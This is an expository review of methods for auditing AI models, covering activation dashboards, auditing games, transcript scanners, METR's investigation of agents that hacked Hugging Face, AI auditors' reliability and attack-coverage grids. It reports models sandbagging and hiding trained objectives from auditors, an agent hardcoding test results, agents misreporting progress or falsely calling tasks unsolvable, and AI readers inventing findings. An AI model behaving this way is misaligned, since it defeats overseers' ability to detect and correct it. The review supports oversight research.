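Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find better directions than single neurons, but reading only a feature's top examples can still mislead, because the feature may also be active on texts its label doesn't cover. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a user examines a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool plots each text by how active the feature is and how well the text fits the label. One text with high activation but a poor fit is about a factory, which shows that the feature responds to the word "plant" as well as the topic. Twelve students gave the tool average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, but the study didn't compare it with an ordinary dashboard.

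A feature that fails to activate on relevant text is a worse problem for an auditor than one that activates on irrelevant text, because a dashboard of active examples never shows the failures. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's examples, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 activated on at most a fifth. Human annotators, who didn't know where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples, so bad test texts don't explain the failures.

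The six percent figure may be too low for features in general, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened. This reduced their sample from 10,000 features to 2,061. Larger autoencoders also had less reliable features on average.

If 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception and a "deception" feature responds to 20 of those 40, an auditor who reads every highlighted transcript finds only those 20. The examples on the dashboard all look right, and nothing on it indicates that the other 20 exist. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study likewise saw the documents their searches retrieved but not the relevant ones they missed.

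The five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer often wanted to see the whole article instead of a snippet, because a feature can respond to words outside the snippet. When a user copies a snippet into the test box, the feature may respond differently than it did in the full article.

Better sampling would help with some of this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model that labels a feature receives up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. A second model then has to use the label to tell active texts from inactive ones, including inactive texts that activate a similar feature. A dashboard could show people the same mix of examples.

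Label scores can also miss faulty features. Kim and colleagues had three experts use DECODE, a tool for diagnosing faulty features and labels, on 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 model. Some features were noisy, meaning their examples had no common pattern. An automatic rule based on scores and similarity classed only 10% of the noisy features as noisy and 58% as well explained. The experts identified between 67% and 87% of them as noisy. One of the researchers classified the 233 features used in this comparison, with help from a language model, so the percentages measure agreement with that researcher's judgment.

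All three experts concluded that about half of the 16,384 features were well explained and that most of the rest were noisy. But each expert classified only about 100 features by hand, and software extended their decisions to the others. The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the software's between 0.23 and 0.29, on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy that counts all five categories equally. The reference features were unusually hard, which probably lowers both sets of scores, but "about half" is still a rough estimate. One expert also tended to read the machine-written explanations before the texts. Kim and colleagues think this influenced three of that expert's decisions, and recommend showing the texts first.

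### People in auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can discover a behaviour that other researchers have trained into a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective.

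The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but it does not show that a display of activations helps them do it. A team's success also depends on its members' skill and on the other methods they try, including ordinary prompts. Four teams are also too few to rule out chance. Even if the losing team had been the only one without access to the model's internals, that would happen by chance one time in four. To measure the display's effect, researchers would need to give many teams the same access to the model and show its features to only some of them.

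Taylor and colleagues ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some models, including ones that weren't sandbagging, had odd behaviors meant to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to detect deception from a model's activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

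| Model | Truth | Auditors' belief that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their calibration was also poor. After the first phase, they reported being more than 90% sure that each innocent model was guilty, and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated these percentages.

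The probes had pointed to Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act. They had some reason not to, since the probes also responded to harmless habits such as Baobab's double negatives. After the game, the researchers concluded that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have given the auditors more confidence in some of the probes. A display that highlights those tokens makes this easier. It might not have changed the verdicts, though, because the auditors could already see that the double negatives were causing false alarms and had no way to subtract their effect.

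No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared human auditors with and without an activation display. The closest is the PatchLens experiment, which tested learning. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people without AI training to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on how language models are built. Everyone then answered 13 questions about how such models produce text.

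PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for the others. Chance could explain the difference, since the uncertainty range runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. PatchLens users nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30), though chance could explain that difference too. They reported less mental demand and were much more likely to write their own prompts (21 of 32 people, compared with 1 of 29). The experiment does not show whether either tool would help someone find a fault. Lincroft and colleagues also cite earlier research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted interpretability tools too much.

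### AuditBench and its automated investigators

Human teams are scarce, and they can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russian interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each behaviour.

The versions differ in two ways. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. All of them were then trained to be less likely to confess. Half learned by imitating answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

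The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if an LLM judge decided that any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of tool and model 16 times. The scoring favours tools that suggest many ideas, because a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one still succeeds. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, accusing an innocent model counted as a failure.

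The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools used only prompts and outputs. For each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent read the results. One tool had the target continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%). When the agent had to write the prompts for these methods itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the gains seem to have come from the variety of the prompts.

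Five other tools read or altered activations. One listed the most active features from a sparse autoencoder, and another, an activation oracle, was a model trained to describe activations in words. The five tools' average effect depended on how the target model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with chat alone | Average success with an activation tool |
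|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Imitation only | About 34% | About 34% |
| Documents | Also examples to avoid | – | 3.5 points lower than chat |
| Example conversations | Also examples to avoid | – | 3.8 points lower than chat |

Each class contains 14 models, so each tool had 224 runs per class. The gain from 40.2% to 46.9% amounts to about 15 more successes per tool. The researchers had used six of the 14 models in that class while developing the tools, which may have made the gain larger. The same was true of the class in the second row, but there was almost no gain there.

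On average, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any class, though they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the list of features, some of which concerned AI governance and regulation. It succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 of 16) and with two of the tools that use only prompts and outputs (15 of 16 each). The researchers picked this case as an illustration and had used this model while developing the tools.

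The agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human auditor who had seen such cheating before might have made the connection, but might also have missed the feature among hundreds of others.

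AuditBench also doesn't test a visual display. The agent read features as text, after software had removed positions whose features didn't form a coherent theme. A display might help people scan the remaining features, as AgentGUI's cards helped people scan transcripts, but it can't add evidence that isn't in the activations.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to see in activations than natural ones. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using unexpected behaviour they found in ordinary use. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

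The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction task. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim that an edit would change the behaviour, then estimated how likely the claim was to be true. The claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions the predictor could also consult an activation tool up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text.

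None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and predictors from three companies, and it held even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

The predictor used the tools' outputs, but the helpful and misleading ones cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. An LLM judge searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements of cause and found them for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

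Karvonen and colleagues think dashboards help more in auditing games because narrow training to plant a behaviour leaves traces that don't fit the current conversation, such as features related to regulation in a chat about something else. An auditor can look for these traces. A natural behaviour is often caused by the prompt itself, so the relevant features look ordinary. If they are right, success in auditing games overstates how much a dashboard can help an auditor of a normal commercial model.

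The test is limited because the predictor had to judge a proposed cause, whereas many researchers value these tools for suggesting causes nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. However, four cases is a small sample, and a cause is easier to guess when someone has already described the behaviour clearly.

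### What outputs conceal

Defenders of activation tools reply that the tools are meant for cases where a model's outputs can't be trusted. A model might recognize that it is being tested and behave well without mentioning it, and reading its outputs wouldn't reveal this. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation tools matter most where no other method can check the answer. Anthropic has used them this way, for example to look for signs that its models suspected a test without saying so. But without another way to check the answer, it is hard to know how far to trust the tool, and Anthropic hedged most of those findings. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard failure on questions with known answers as a bad sign for questions whose answers can't be checked.

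Cedar gives the defenders their best support. Its wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, and auditors who relied on transcripts and prompts cleared it. The probes correctly suggested deception across many of the tests, but they were useless for Oak. Further training finally exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct answer to a test question. That method uses neither a display of activations nor a closer reading of the transcripts, and an outside auditor can use it only if the developer allows the model to be trained.

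AuditBench provides evidence against the idea that activation tools are best at revealing what models hide. The tools did worse than chat alone on the models with the strongest training against confession, where they should have had their largest advantage. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor might hope to see such selective behaviour in the activations, but no activation tool helped to find it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent worked out the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

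Neither AuditBench nor the counterfactual study tested attribution graphs. Such graphs might do better on questions of cause because their arrows represent how one feature contributes to another, the connection the predictor was missing. Karvonen and colleagues mention this possibility and two others. The connection may be present in the activations but not visible with current tools, or investigators may need more help using the tools they have.

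## Reports from evaluators at work

AuditBench used an AI agent to read text and look for hidden behaviour, and evaluators who test real models have also begun to use AI for much of their reading. Most of their published accounts describe tools they or their partners built. These accounts are good evidence of what evaluators use and what they have found, but weaker evidence of how well the tools would work for anyone else.

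### What a pass rate leaves out

Evaluators usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts in which an agent completes its task. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes how staff at the UK's AI Security Institute examined the transcripts behind their own pass rates. The transcripts, many as long as a novel, covered 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models, or ten attempts per exercise for each model.

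Some of the failures had little to do with ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult exercises, and in about 30% of their messages they effectively stated that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn.

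If an agent solves 35% of its attempts and a detector stops another 30% before they can succeed, the agent has solved half of the attempts it could finish (35 ÷ 70). Anyone who gets around the detector therefore has a more capable hacking tool than the pass rate indicates. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, the institute adds that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they misreport their progress or take disruptive actions.

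Transluce reports a similar discovery with Docent, its tool for exploring transcripts with the help of language models. Docent showed that GPT-4o, while attempting a set of hacking tasks called InterCode, had tried to use software packages missing from its test environment. Adding the packages raised its solve rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the missing packages accounted for about 30% of its failures (9.4 of 31.4 percentage points).

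Docent's developers made this discovery themselves, and they don't compare the tool with other ways of finding the problem. A text search might have been enough, since *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* lists "command not found" and "module not found" among the error messages that a simple program can look for. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* also credits the tool with helping to align Anthropic's Claude 4 and to explain a drop in performance between two versions of OpenAI's Codex, but these too are a developer's claims about its own product.

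*Seven simple steps*, which has no authors from Transluce, credits Docent's developers with finding a flaw in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages in the test showed a folder named "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. So other evaluators accept that the problem was real, though this isn't evidence that Docent finds more problems than other tools.

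### Building a scanner and checking it

The AI Security Institute worked with the company Meridian Labs to build its own tool, Inspect Scout. Scout runs scanners, which are small programs that read part of a transcript and return a result, such as a count or a category. Some scanners match text, and others ask a language model a question. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* mentions ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and for calls to tools that don't exist.

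*Seven simple steps* sets out a workflow for Scout. Evaluators define a question, organize the transcripts, read some of them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, check it against human labels and only then use the results. The paper's example begins with surprisingly low scores on hacking tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and saw agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few cases, because models refuse in many ways.

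Next they had a language model read each whole transcript and choose one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. They tried this on 10 transcripts and then on 20, and noticed that the model sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. They changed its instructions to prevent this.

To check the finished scanner, they compared it with human labels on 400 transcripts. It chose the right category for 99.0% of them. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, it had an F1 score of 0.998. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms:

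F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses).

The scanner made hardly any mistakes. If 200 of the 400 transcripts contained refusals, one miss and no false alarms would give an F1 score of 398 ÷ 399, or 0.997.

Refusals are relatively easy to recognize, however, and a researcher on the project supplied the labels. After reviewing the results, the researchers widened their definition of indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same transcripts, which is a weaker test than using new ones. It is also unclear which model produced the score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but reports the result for Claude Sonnet 4. The result also doesn't show how well a similar scanner would detect something subtler, such as an agent misleading its user.

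Scout's display supports this routine without a map. A user can search messages, read the scanner's explanation with references to the messages it is based on, and record the correct label. Users mostly need charts at the end, for example to compare the number of refusals between models.

A second government evaluator, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the approach. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, it describes how it built and used AI tools to find cheating in its own tests. But CAISI is not an independent judge of Scout, since it contributed to *Seven simple steps* and helped shape Scout's features.

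### One run on a timeline

An evaluator who uses several scanners gets a separate list from each and has to work out how the lists fit together. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes software from the AI Security Institute that puts the results of many scanners on one timeline. Each step on the timeline is one output of the main agent, so the timeline shows the order of events but not how long they took. Users can follow any event or label back to the transcript.

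The researchers demonstrate Transect on a single run of almost 13 million tokens. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper on a question taken from an unpublished paper by human researchers. It made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times to do parts of the job. The sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to help with permissions and other technical problems. Transect's timeline has six layers.

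| Layer | How the software obtains it |
|---|---|
| Size of the agent's working memory, including eight points where software condensed it | From the record |
| Operator's messages | From the record |
| Sub-agents' starts and returns | From the record, with a language model labelling each one's assignment |
| First appearance of each reference | By matching text |
| Type of research activity, such as debugging or hypothesising | Labels from a language model |
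| Stage of this particular project, such as building a benchmark or writing up | Labels from a language model |

Together, the layers show a long opening stretch in which the agent set up its tools and the operator often had to help. Most of the early literature search followed. The agent then alternated between building benchmarks and testing its method, and spent the last part writing and reviewing its manuscript. Writing and self-review used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens in the paper's breakdown, while devising a solution used about 22,000. The breakdown counts tokens differently from the 13 million total. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs had the label "hypothesising".

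The evaluators who ran the original test had already noticed that agents wrote thorough papers with few new ideas. Transect quantified this pattern and showed where it occurred. The numbers depend on the labels, though, and each output could have only one. If an agent formed a hypothesis while doing something else, the label would probably describe the other activity, so Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

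Claude Opus 4.7 also did the labelling, so the same model worked on both sides of the evaluation. It labelled each output five times, and a grey strip under the labels gets darker where the five disagree. Five labels make ten pairs, of which four disagree if one label differs from the rest and six disagree in a three–two split. All five labels for research activity matched on 474 outputs (81.7%). The strip helps find doubtful labels, but it stays pale if the model makes the same mistake all five times. The researchers say that checking the labels' accuracy would require independent human labels, which they did not collect for this run.

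A timeline can also suggest connections that aren't there. A new project stage began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages (32%), which might look as though the messages had changed the agent's course. But the run had 129 stages in 580 outputs, so a new one began at about 22% of outputs. If the starts were scattered at random, the chance of at least one within any three steps would be

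1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 53%.

New stages were therefore less common after operator messages than after a random point, probably because many of the messages came during the long opening stretch. Pilditch and colleagues describe their figures as counts, not effects, but they don't give this comparison, and a user wouldn't see it in the timeline.

One of the clearest findings came from looking up both papers' references in public databases, which required no timeline. The researchers found no match for 18 of the agent's 46 references, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. A missing match doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but reviewers can use it to decide what to check first.

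The main text reports no test of Transect with users. Its developers set up the analysis, read the display and drew the conclusions themselves. Nobody has compared Transect with Scout's separate lists or with an ordinary transcript viewer.

### About 1,300 transcripts in six days

The largest published reading effort came after agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked.

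The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If a transcript averages one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish it. Reading all 1,300 would take that person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators instead used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with several levels of sub-agents, to look for patterns and select a few excerpts for people to read. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits, an average of about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An auditor without the developer's help would have had to pay for the credits, and even then might not have been able to work as fast.

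METR gives three reasons to doubt its AI readers. First, they made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Second, they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. Third, the readers may have been deceptive themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but the team was not confident that they would have noticed.

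The investigators tried to check their AI readers' work, but it ran to well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

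METR had little to gain from admitting these weaknesses. Its account also shows how errors can get into a chart. A chart with missing data can look as complete as a correct one. In another chart, of messages over time, METR merged two categories because its classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart. Merging them loses some detail but avoids showing readers a distinction that the data can't support.

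### How often AI auditors are right

METR's doubts led two outside researchers to measure how reliable such readers are. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used transcripts that METR had published in 2025 with labels from human reviewers. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the transcripts, then compared their verdicts with the human labels.

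At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) and around 80% of the sandbagging. Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its written reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they stayed close to METR's original wording to keep the results comparable.

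How much work a 5% false-alarm rate creates depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. The table applies the sandbagging figures to 10,000 transcripts.

| Share of transcripts with sandbagging | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flagged transcripts that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 2% |

In the last row, a person would have to read 508 transcripts to confirm eight cases, and would miss two more among the 9,492 left unread. Lowering the threshold to catch those two would add false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough when an auditor must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

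The second conclusion holds better for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them:

estimated share = (share flagged − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05).

If 1% of transcripts contain sandbagging, the AI flags 5.75% and the formula correctly gives 1%. But if the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is really 6%, the AI flags 6.74% and the formula gives 2.3%, more than double the true rate. The auditor therefore needs to measure the error rates on a sample of the transcripts under review instead of using rates from another test.

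These results also provide little evidence about the accuracy of METR's investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the five models, and deciding whether one transcript contains a known kind of cheating is easier than explaining what hundreds of agents did together.

### What red-teamers ask for

Interviews with red-teamers show more demand for better judges than for better visualizations. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, in which coverage and variety matter. Amplio's map was meant for this kind of work, yet the findings include no request for a map or any other visual display.

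The interviewees worried more about whether they could trust an automated verdict. One complained that LLM judges give different scores to the same prompt, which makes it hard to set a threshold. Another wanted people to test a judge on the task at hand before relying on it. Most trusted human judgment more, but only eight described using it in their own evaluations. One obstacle was the amount of material, since a competition one of them helped run produced more than two million chats. Another was access, since one lab lost access to OpenAI's models because its research involved harmful content.

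The interviewees didn't ask for visual tools, but this is only weak evidence that red-teamers wouldn't benefit from them. The interviews focused on how people create and evaluate data sets, and people seldom ask for a kind of tool they haven't tried. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company red teams may have different needs. Nineteen worked with single prompts, which are easier to manage in a list than long conversations are. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, not the interviewees, recommend following conversations as they unfold to find the point at which harmless requests turn harmful. A timeline might help with that.

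The attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on one another. They posted screenshots of successful attacks on Twitter and Reddit, adapted other people's prompts and took care to give credit. A few people collected and annotated the best examples for the others. One interviewee compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete", and many were content not to know why an attack succeeded. For people who work this way, a shared library that records who wrote each attack and what it was based on would probably be more useful than a map of embeddings.

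### Reading the selection or checking the analysis

When AI does most of the reading, a person can read the passages it selects or check how it reached its conclusions. METR's investigators mainly read selections, as reviewers do with Hodoscope's ranked list. People then judge particular cases, which is the task the interviewees most trusted them to do. But they also depend on what was selected, and METR feared that its AI readers had chosen anecdotes that made the agents look better, or more impressive, than they were.

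A display for this role should open the original text rather than a summary, with enough context before and after. *Seven simple steps* suggests that five turns on either side of an important moment can be more helpful than the whole transcript. The display should also show the reason for each selection and include some transcripts that the AI passed over, so that the reader can find misses as well as false alarms.

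Checking the analysis requires a different display, one that shows the definition of each category, the instructions the AI received, the messages it relied on and its results on transcripts with human labels. Scout and Transect both offer much of this, and Transect also stores the model's answer behind every label. A count of the transcripts entering and leaving each step would be simple to add and might have exposed the missing data in METR's draft chart, which nobody could have noticed by reading excerpts.

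Pilditch and colleagues warn that an LLM judge produces more text for someone to interpret, and METR's thousand pages show how quickly text can accumulate. A clear explanation may also persuade people to accept a wrong conclusion, because they often rely too much on automated advice.

The better role depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the claim is about how often agents cheat, thousands of labels have to be accurate, so the auditor has to check the method, and striking excerpts add almost nothing. Someone has to read the original record before accusing a particular agent of one serious act. METR needed both kinds of evidence within six days. METR's list of mistakes would be good material for an experiment. Researchers could plant similar errors in an AI's analysis, give some people the selected excerpts and others a record of each step, and count the errors each group finds.

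## What a display of coverage can establish

Even a flawless analysis of METR's transcripts would have described only what those agents did, and auditors usually also want to know about cases nobody has looked at. Coverage is the share of a stated set of possible inputs, behaviours or failure types that someone has tested or read. Some tools show coverage as a grid of filled and empty cells, while others leave users to judge it from how full a map looks.

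### The choice of denominator

Expressing coverage as a share requires a denominator. Because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, auditors group prompts into categories and count how many categories their tests include. The result depends on how they define the categories.

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 932 papers on attacks against language models to build a grid of 24 cells. Its four rows are attackers' aims, and its six columns are the kinds of defence an attack gets around. Three public benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover six cells, two of them only partially, meaning that a benchmark includes between one and four relevant methods. The paper also sorts the attacks into 507 types, about 80% of which belong to those six cells. Coverage can be counted by row or by column as well.

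| Unit | Total | Touched by the three benchmarks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Cell, ignoring partial coverage | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Attacker's aim (row) | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Defence (column) | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Attack type in a touched cell | 507 | 409 | 81% |

All five percentages describe the same tests. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because the number of types reflects where researchers have published most. One row contains 377 of the 507 types. But counting cells gives a cell with one type the same weight as a cell with 125. Neither method accounts for how likely or how harmful the attacks are, so an auditor of a particular product would need weights based on that product's risks.

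Touching a cell is also a low standard. Iyer and colleagues count even a cell of 125 types as fully covered if a benchmark has five relevant methods in it. HarmBench's 18 methods are spread over four cells that contain 364 types. The 81% is therefore the share of types in cells where something has been tested, which is far larger than the share of types that have been tested.

The list of 507 types, drawn from 932 papers, is also incomplete. One of the six touched cells contains none of these types, although two of the benchmarks already tested it.

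### Pairs and full combinations

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scheme for prompt injection, a family of attacks in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. It describes each case by nine yes-or-no properties, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Covering all of them would be difficult, so the paper checks pairs of properties. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 144 combinations in total.

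Nine benchmarks together covered about 87% of the 144 combinations, leaving 19 untested. Of those 19, 15 were among the 36 combinations where both properties had their less common value, so 41.7% of these unusual cases were untested.

Pairs are much easier to cover than full combinations. Every test case has a value for all nine properties, so it covers 36 of the 144 pairwise combinations, and six well-chosen cases can cover them all. In the first case, every property is "no". Each property is then "yes" in three of the other five cases, with a different set of three for each property. There are ten such sets, enough for nine properties. Any two sets overlap, so any two properties are both "yes" in at least one case. Because the sets differ, each property is also "yes" in a case where the other is "no". A display could therefore truthfully show 100% pairwise coverage when only six of the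 512 full combinations, or about 1%, have been tested.

The number of test cases is also a poor guide to coverage. One of the nine benchmarks, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attack texts but only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues classified it by scenario, so it covers at most four of the 512 combinations. The texts may differ in ways that these labels don't record, but a map with one dot per text would look far fuller than the grid.

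### What a flat map preserves

A map of embeddings doesn't state the total against which to measure coverage, and a viewer who uses the picture's area instead may be misled, because a flat picture can't reproduce all the distances between embeddings. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If four equally different kinds of failure sit at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so two of the six pairs look less related than the rest. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 equidistant points, so the 768-dimensional embeddings that Amplio uses allow up to 769.

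Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, proved that when there are more equidistant points than the map has room for, the best layout by t-SNE's own criterion puts them all on one spot, though the software may stop at a less extreme layout. They also proved that, with any mapping method, if many points are scattered at random over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point on a flat map of limited size will be very close to some point that is far from it in the original space.

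t-SNE tries to preserve neighbours instead of distances. It first converts the distance d between each point i and every other point j into a closeness score:

closeness of j to i = exp(−d² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all points other than i).

The software chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point, so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It scores closeness on the map with a similar formula, then moves the dots until the two sets of scores match as well as possible. Its measure of mismatch penalizes separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. UMAP similarly pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), UMAP pulls harder than t-SNE and so produces more compact clusters.

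Since the widths adapt to the data, a tight group of near-identical prompts may take up as much room on the map as a loose group of varied ones. The distance between two clusters doesn't indicate how different they are. The blank space between them depends partly on how strongly the method pulls points together, so it doesn't measure how much is untested. An item that belongs to two groups may appear inside one of them rather than between them. De Bodt and colleagues give the example, on a map of human genomes, of a child whose parents come from different continents. A transcript with two kinds of misconduct might similarly appear in only one cluster.

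The clusters on a t-SNE map may be much weaker than they look. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that t-SNE draws the same picture if every squared distance grows by the same amount C. In the closeness formula, this multiplies the top and the bottom by exp(−C ÷ 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 2 apart between them, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 96 gives 97 and 100, or distances of about 9.85 and 10. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but the map still shows them as clearly as before.

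Very similar data can also produce different pictures. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1% and got very different maps. In another experiment, adding one point to the middle of data with two clusters made both clusters disappear from the map. UMAP can distort even data that is already flat. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) describes a test on 1,000 points in a flat ring, in which UMAP started from the correct layout and still added curves that weren't in the data.

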